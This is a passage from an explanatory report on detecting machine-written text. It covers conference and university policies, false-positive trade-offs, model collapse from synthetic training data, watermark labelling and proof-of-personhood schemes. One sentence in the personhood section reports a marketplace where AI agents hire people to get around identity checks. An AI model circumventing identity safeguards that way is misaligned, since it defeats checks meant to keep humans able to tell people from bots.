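ICLR, another large machine learning conference, gives detectors a smaller role. In late 2025, the researcher Graham Neubig suspected that a model had written some of the reviews of his submission and asked for help on social media (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). Pangram then screened the conference's reviews and labeled about a fifth of them fully machine-written.

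ICLR's 2026 rules allow authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclose the use and take responsibility for the result. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* explains that the organizers use detectors only to choose which papers need a closer look. The organizers can reject a paper for careless, undisclosed use, especially if it led to false claims or invented references.

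This arrangement can work with a much higher false positive rate (FPR). ICLR received nearly 20,000 submissions, so a detector with an FPR of 1% would send at most about 200 honest papers for extra checks. The organizers would have to spend time on those checks, but they wouldn't reject any paper because of the detector alone. However, the people doing the checks would have to judge each paper independently, which may be hard if they already know that a detector flagged it.

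Many journals also rely on disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has since 2023 asked authors to disclose their use of AI and not to list a chatbot as an author. Relying on disclosure avoids wrongly flagging anyone but misses authors who use AI without saying so. Journals could check the declarations with a detector, but detectors miss so many rewritten abstracts that a negative result would be weak evidence that an author had told the truth.

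### Universities

Universities can tolerate the fewest false positives, because a wrong flag can lead to a misconduct case against a student who has no easy way to prove innocence. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, after estimating how many papers it would wrongly flag. Australian Catholic University stopped using the same tool in March 2025. Other universities still use detectors, but they may have to justify relying on them, as the British ombudsman's decision on a second-language student's complaint shows.

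The best detectors have since become much more accurate, and might wrongly flag about 15 of Vanderbilt's papers a year instead of 750. Whether a university can accept even 15 depends on how it uses a flag. The harm may be small if a flag only leads a teacher to ask about the essay, but if it counts as proof, 15 students a year could face punishment for work they did themselves.

Universities can get a second source of evidence under the EU's rules, which include educational organizations among the experts who can request access to watermark detectors. A watermark test would not settle a case by itself, though. The version history that NeurIPS demanded is better suited to a rule about how someone may use AI, because it records how the text developed. But a university has to ask for it before students start writing, since students who don't expect to need old drafts may not keep them.

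## What would follow if detection lasts and if it fails

Post-hoc detection could keep working on most machine text, work only on text that nobody has disguised, or fail entirely. The evidence on rewriting services suggests that the situation at the end of 2026 is closest to the second outcome, but institutions have to plan for all three.

### If detection keeps working

If detection lasts, outsiders could check how people use AI without help from AI companies or publishers. Visokay and colleagues needed only a public web archive and detectors to estimate how much of the web is machine-made and where that text appears. They ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how important those sites are. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked sites contained machine text, compared with 11.6% on the highest-ranked ones. The two lowest-ranked groups,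 which include many small businesses and personal sites, accounted for 79% of the growth in machine text since December 2021. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in about 9%, mostly in small local papers.

If detection lasts, it would also work on text from models whose developers don't mark their output. A regulator could, for example, detect unlabelled machine text from an open model, though it would often struggle to tell which model produced it.

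One drawback is that detection depends on a few companies. Visokay and colleagues didn't treat the commercial version of Pangram as an independent check on the open version, because the two make such similar errors. NeurIPS and ICLR used Pangram too. If it failed to detect a new model's output, conferences and researchers would all miss the same text, and the agreement between their results would be falsely reassuring. The best general language models could provide a check, but they belong to companies whose own models' output would be tested.

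Institutions would also have to keep testing the detectors, because a new version could make different mistakes. Establishing a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 human texts per group, so ten groups of students would require about 30,000. Some of the texts would have to come from supervised writing, so that they resembled current work.

If detection lasts, people would probably also have less anonymity. Models that recognize faint patterns in machine writing can also recognize people by their writing, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when it identified who wrote more than half of a set of anonymous reviews. A whistleblower could have a model reword a letter to hide their style, but a good detector might flag the letter, and the recipient might dismiss it as fake. If detection failed, anonymity wouldn't necessarily return, because a model could learn to write like people in general while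 each person's style stayed as recognizable as before.

### Machine text in training data

AI developers have their own reason to want detection to last. They train new models on web pages, and *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that they must assume any large crawl contains an unknown amount of machine text. This could lead to model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output represent human writing less accurately, starting with its rarer forms.

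Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained two small models on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on the previous generation's output. The damage depended heavily on the method used to select each token. After nine rounds, SmolLM2's perplexity on real articles had risen from 13.4 to 14.8 with sampling from the full probability distribution, and to 90 when the most likely token was always selected.

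Drayson and colleagues then mixed human and machine text without labeling which was which. A detector estimated how likely each text was to be human, and they used its estimates to decide which texts to train on more often. This prevented collapse, and it improved performance when there was enough human text. The experiment used small models and encyclopedia articles, so the method might work less well on a web crawl.

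How much filtering developers need is disputed. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, for a simplified model, that the harm generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites this work as showing that a share of 0.1% can be enough to stop further progress.

No current detector could reliably meet that standard on the web. If 24% of pages are machine-made and a filter removes 97% of them without discarding any human pages, about 0.9% of the remaining pages are still machine-made. Getting down to 0.1% would require removing about 99.7% of the machine-made pages.

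Others argue that the alarming results come from unrealistic experiments. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, point out that many early studies trained each later model only on its predecessor's output. A 2026 study of clinical notes, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, also trained later models only on synthetic text, and their perplexity on real notes rose more than eightfold. But on the web, old human text stays available. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data instead of replacing it.

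Part of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. A model that got somewhat worse and then stabilized would have collapsed under one definition, which counts any loss of performance, but not under another, which requires performance to keep getting worse without limit. The researchers think runaway decline is unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare kinds of text, though they don't know how much.

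A detector could make that loss worse. A developer who filtered with the open version of Pangram would throw away more than a quarter of human pages written in English and another language, the kind of less common writing that models are already at risk of losing.

Filtering might also work without identifying machine text. *No Model Required* (2026) tested a filter that selects training texts by their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, calculated from the text alone. This filter significantly increased vocabulary and reduced repetition, while an established filter based on a model's own probabilities had no significant effect on diversity.

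If detection failed because human and machine writing had become identical, machine text would be harmless as training data. But detection could fail on single pages while a small difference remained, and a model trained on millions of pages could learn that difference.

### If detection misses disguised text

In the middle case, rules would catch careless users but miss determined ones. Measurements of AI use would also become less reliable. Suppose 30% of a school's essays are machine-written and a detector catches 97% of unedited machine text. The detector would flag about 29% of all essays. If students then put two thirds of their machine-written essays through a rewriting service, and the detector caught only 4% of the rewritten essays, roughly what Karr and colleagues found for one service, it would flag about 10% of all essays. The school might conclude that its ban was working, even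 though students were using AI as much as before.

Even a low detection rate can deter people who would have to evade detection many times. If each rewritten essay had a 4% chance of being flagged, a student who handed in 40 over a degree would have an 80% chance of at least one flag. But this assumes that the chances are independent. If a rewriting service reliably beats the school's detector, all 40 essays may get through.

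Detection of this quality is probably good enough for homework that hardly affects a grade, because disguising the text takes money or effort and the reward is small. It isn't good enough for a dissertation, where the reward for cheating is larger and a student has months to prepare.

Detection is more promising for product reviews. A single review may be too short to judge, but a seller who buys fake reviews usually needs many of them, and a website can examine them together. It can also check whether the reviewers bought the product. Fake reviews are a problem whoever wrote them, so the website doesn't need to prove that a machine did. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a US rule already bans reviews attributed to people who don't exist, with penalties of up to roughly $50,000 per violation. Even a detector that misses many fakes could make selling them less profitable by helping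 the website choose which reviews to investigate.

Detection is least suited to countering influence campaigns, because a government that runs one can rewrite its messages or use an unmarked model, and does not intend to obey disclosure rules. Labelling the messages that a detector catches might not help much either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that these arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 points, and that labelling them as the work of an AI or a human expert made no difference, even though most participants believed the labels. A detector would be more useful for finding networks of fake accounts, which a platform could then remove.

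### If detection fails

Identifying machine text would then require a mark placed by the developer, a company's records, or evidence that a person was involved.

If statistical detection fails, AI companies could still identify text their models wrote by searching their logs for a match. But they would have to keep private conversations, and a match could reveal which customer had asked for the text. The search would also miss text from models that people run on their own computers.

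Likewise, a missing mark "rules almost nothing out" for a single text, as UNU puts it, but missing marks can be informative across many texts if most machine text is marked. The table shows what share of unmarked texts would be machine-made, assuming no human text carries a mark.

| Machine-made share of all texts | 60% of machine texts marked | 90% marked | 99% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12% | 3% | 0.3% |
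| 50% | 29% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 78% | 47% | 8% |

As machine text becomes more common, a missing mark becomes weaker evidence of human origin. If machines wrote 90% of all text and 90% of their output carried a mark, nearly half of unmarked texts would be machine-made.

Experiments on visible labels suggest that people draw conclusions from a missing label. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. For some participants, three of the six AI images carried a label. The labels lowered people's belief in the events shown in the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly raised their belief in the unlabelled images, by 0.057 standard deviations.

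Some extra trust in the unlabelled images was reasonable, because six of the nine were real, compared with half of all the images. The increase in trust seemed larger for real photographs than for unlabelled AI images, though the study was too small to establish this. The same reaction would be a mistake on a platform that labelled only a few of its AI images.

Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants across two experiments, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, and attributes this to labels making unlabelled images look more human while also making people more suspicious in general.

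Better coverage wouldn't remove every problem, because people also treat labels as a guide to what is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts with AI or human-made images. With labels, people were better at rejecting false claims paired with AI images but worse at rejecting those paired with human-made images. They also believed fewer true claims paired with AI images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

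Explaining a labelling policy may not stop unlabelled items from gaining credibility. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of credibility warnings in which this happened even after researchers had explained the policy to participants.

Without any labels, people would still guess whether a person or a machine made a work, and their guesses might follow their tastes. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to attribute artworks they like to humans, regardless of who or what made them. It isn't clear whether liking a work leads people to think a person made it, or the reverse.

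### Proving that a person is there

Proof of personhood checks the person instead of the content. A person shows once that they are a real and distinct human, then uses an anonymous credential to prove it elsewhere. The best-known system, World, scans people's irises and has verified about 18 million people by its own count.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of 2026. A person's wallet would show a government-issued credential to one approved organization, which would sign a limited number of digital tokens without seeing them, so it couldn't recognize them later. The person's browser would then hand over one token to enter a website. The token would show the website that a person vouched for the visit, without revealing who.

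The limit on tokens makes the scheme useful against fake accounts. If each person could have only one account on a site, someone who wanted 10,000 accounts there would need the credentials of 10,000 people. Today's wallets can't enforce that limit, because one person can hold several pseudonyms with the same issuer.

People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli gives the example of Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and many of the people behind the accounts were at best being paid for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting around identity checks, at a median price of $25. At that price, 10,000 rented identities would cost $250,000, which would deter most spammers but not a government.

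The checks carry their own privacy risks. In Porcelli's current design, a government that ran the issuer would know who held tokens, though not which sites they visited. It could also revoke someone's credential to stop them from getting new tokens. People without a wallet couldn't take part. Biometric systems require people to trust whoever handles their data. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft World design in which face-matching software processes the raw biometric data in a sealed part of a cloud server. World also has a separate method that keeps the check on the user's phone.

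Proof of personhood does not show who wrote a text. Someone with a valid token can paste in a chatbot's answer or let an AI agent use the account, and Porcelli's scheme deliberately allows such delegation. Proof of personhood could therefore replace some uses of detectors against fake accounts, but it would do almost nothing to help a teacher check whether a student wrote an essay.

### Drafts and oral questions

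Schnell compares a detector with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. A detector has only the finished essay, but a teacher can also ask why the student chose an example, then introduce a new assumption and see whether the student can adapt the argument. Each answer can suggest the next question, so the conversation may reveal a difference between two students whose essays look equally good.

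An oral exam tests whether a student understands the essay, which doesn't quite establish who wrote it. A student might study a machine-written essay carefully and answer well, or write every word and then panic. Schnell notes that oral performance also depends on factors such as verbal fluency and time pressure. Second-language students, whom early detectors often flagged wrongly, could therefore be at a disadvantage again.

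Oral questioning also takes time, since 200 students at fifteen minutes each would need 50 hours. Questioning a random tenth of them would take five hours and might still deter cheating, because no student could count on being left out. Supervised writing takes less staff time for large groups, but it can't replace a project that takes weeks.

A university can also require drafts and notes from everyone, so that asking for them isn't an accusation. Schnell warns that some of these records can be manipulated. Drafts and notes are more convincing when the student can also explain the changes.

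These methods would be useful even if detection lasted. Schnell separates the claim that a text resembles machine writing from the claims that a machine produced it, that a particular student used the machine, and that doing so broke a rule. A perfect detector would show only where the words came from. Drafts and questions can help with the other claims, but they work best when the writer is known and willing to cooperate. An anonymous writer may be unable to share drafts or answer questions without revealing who they are.
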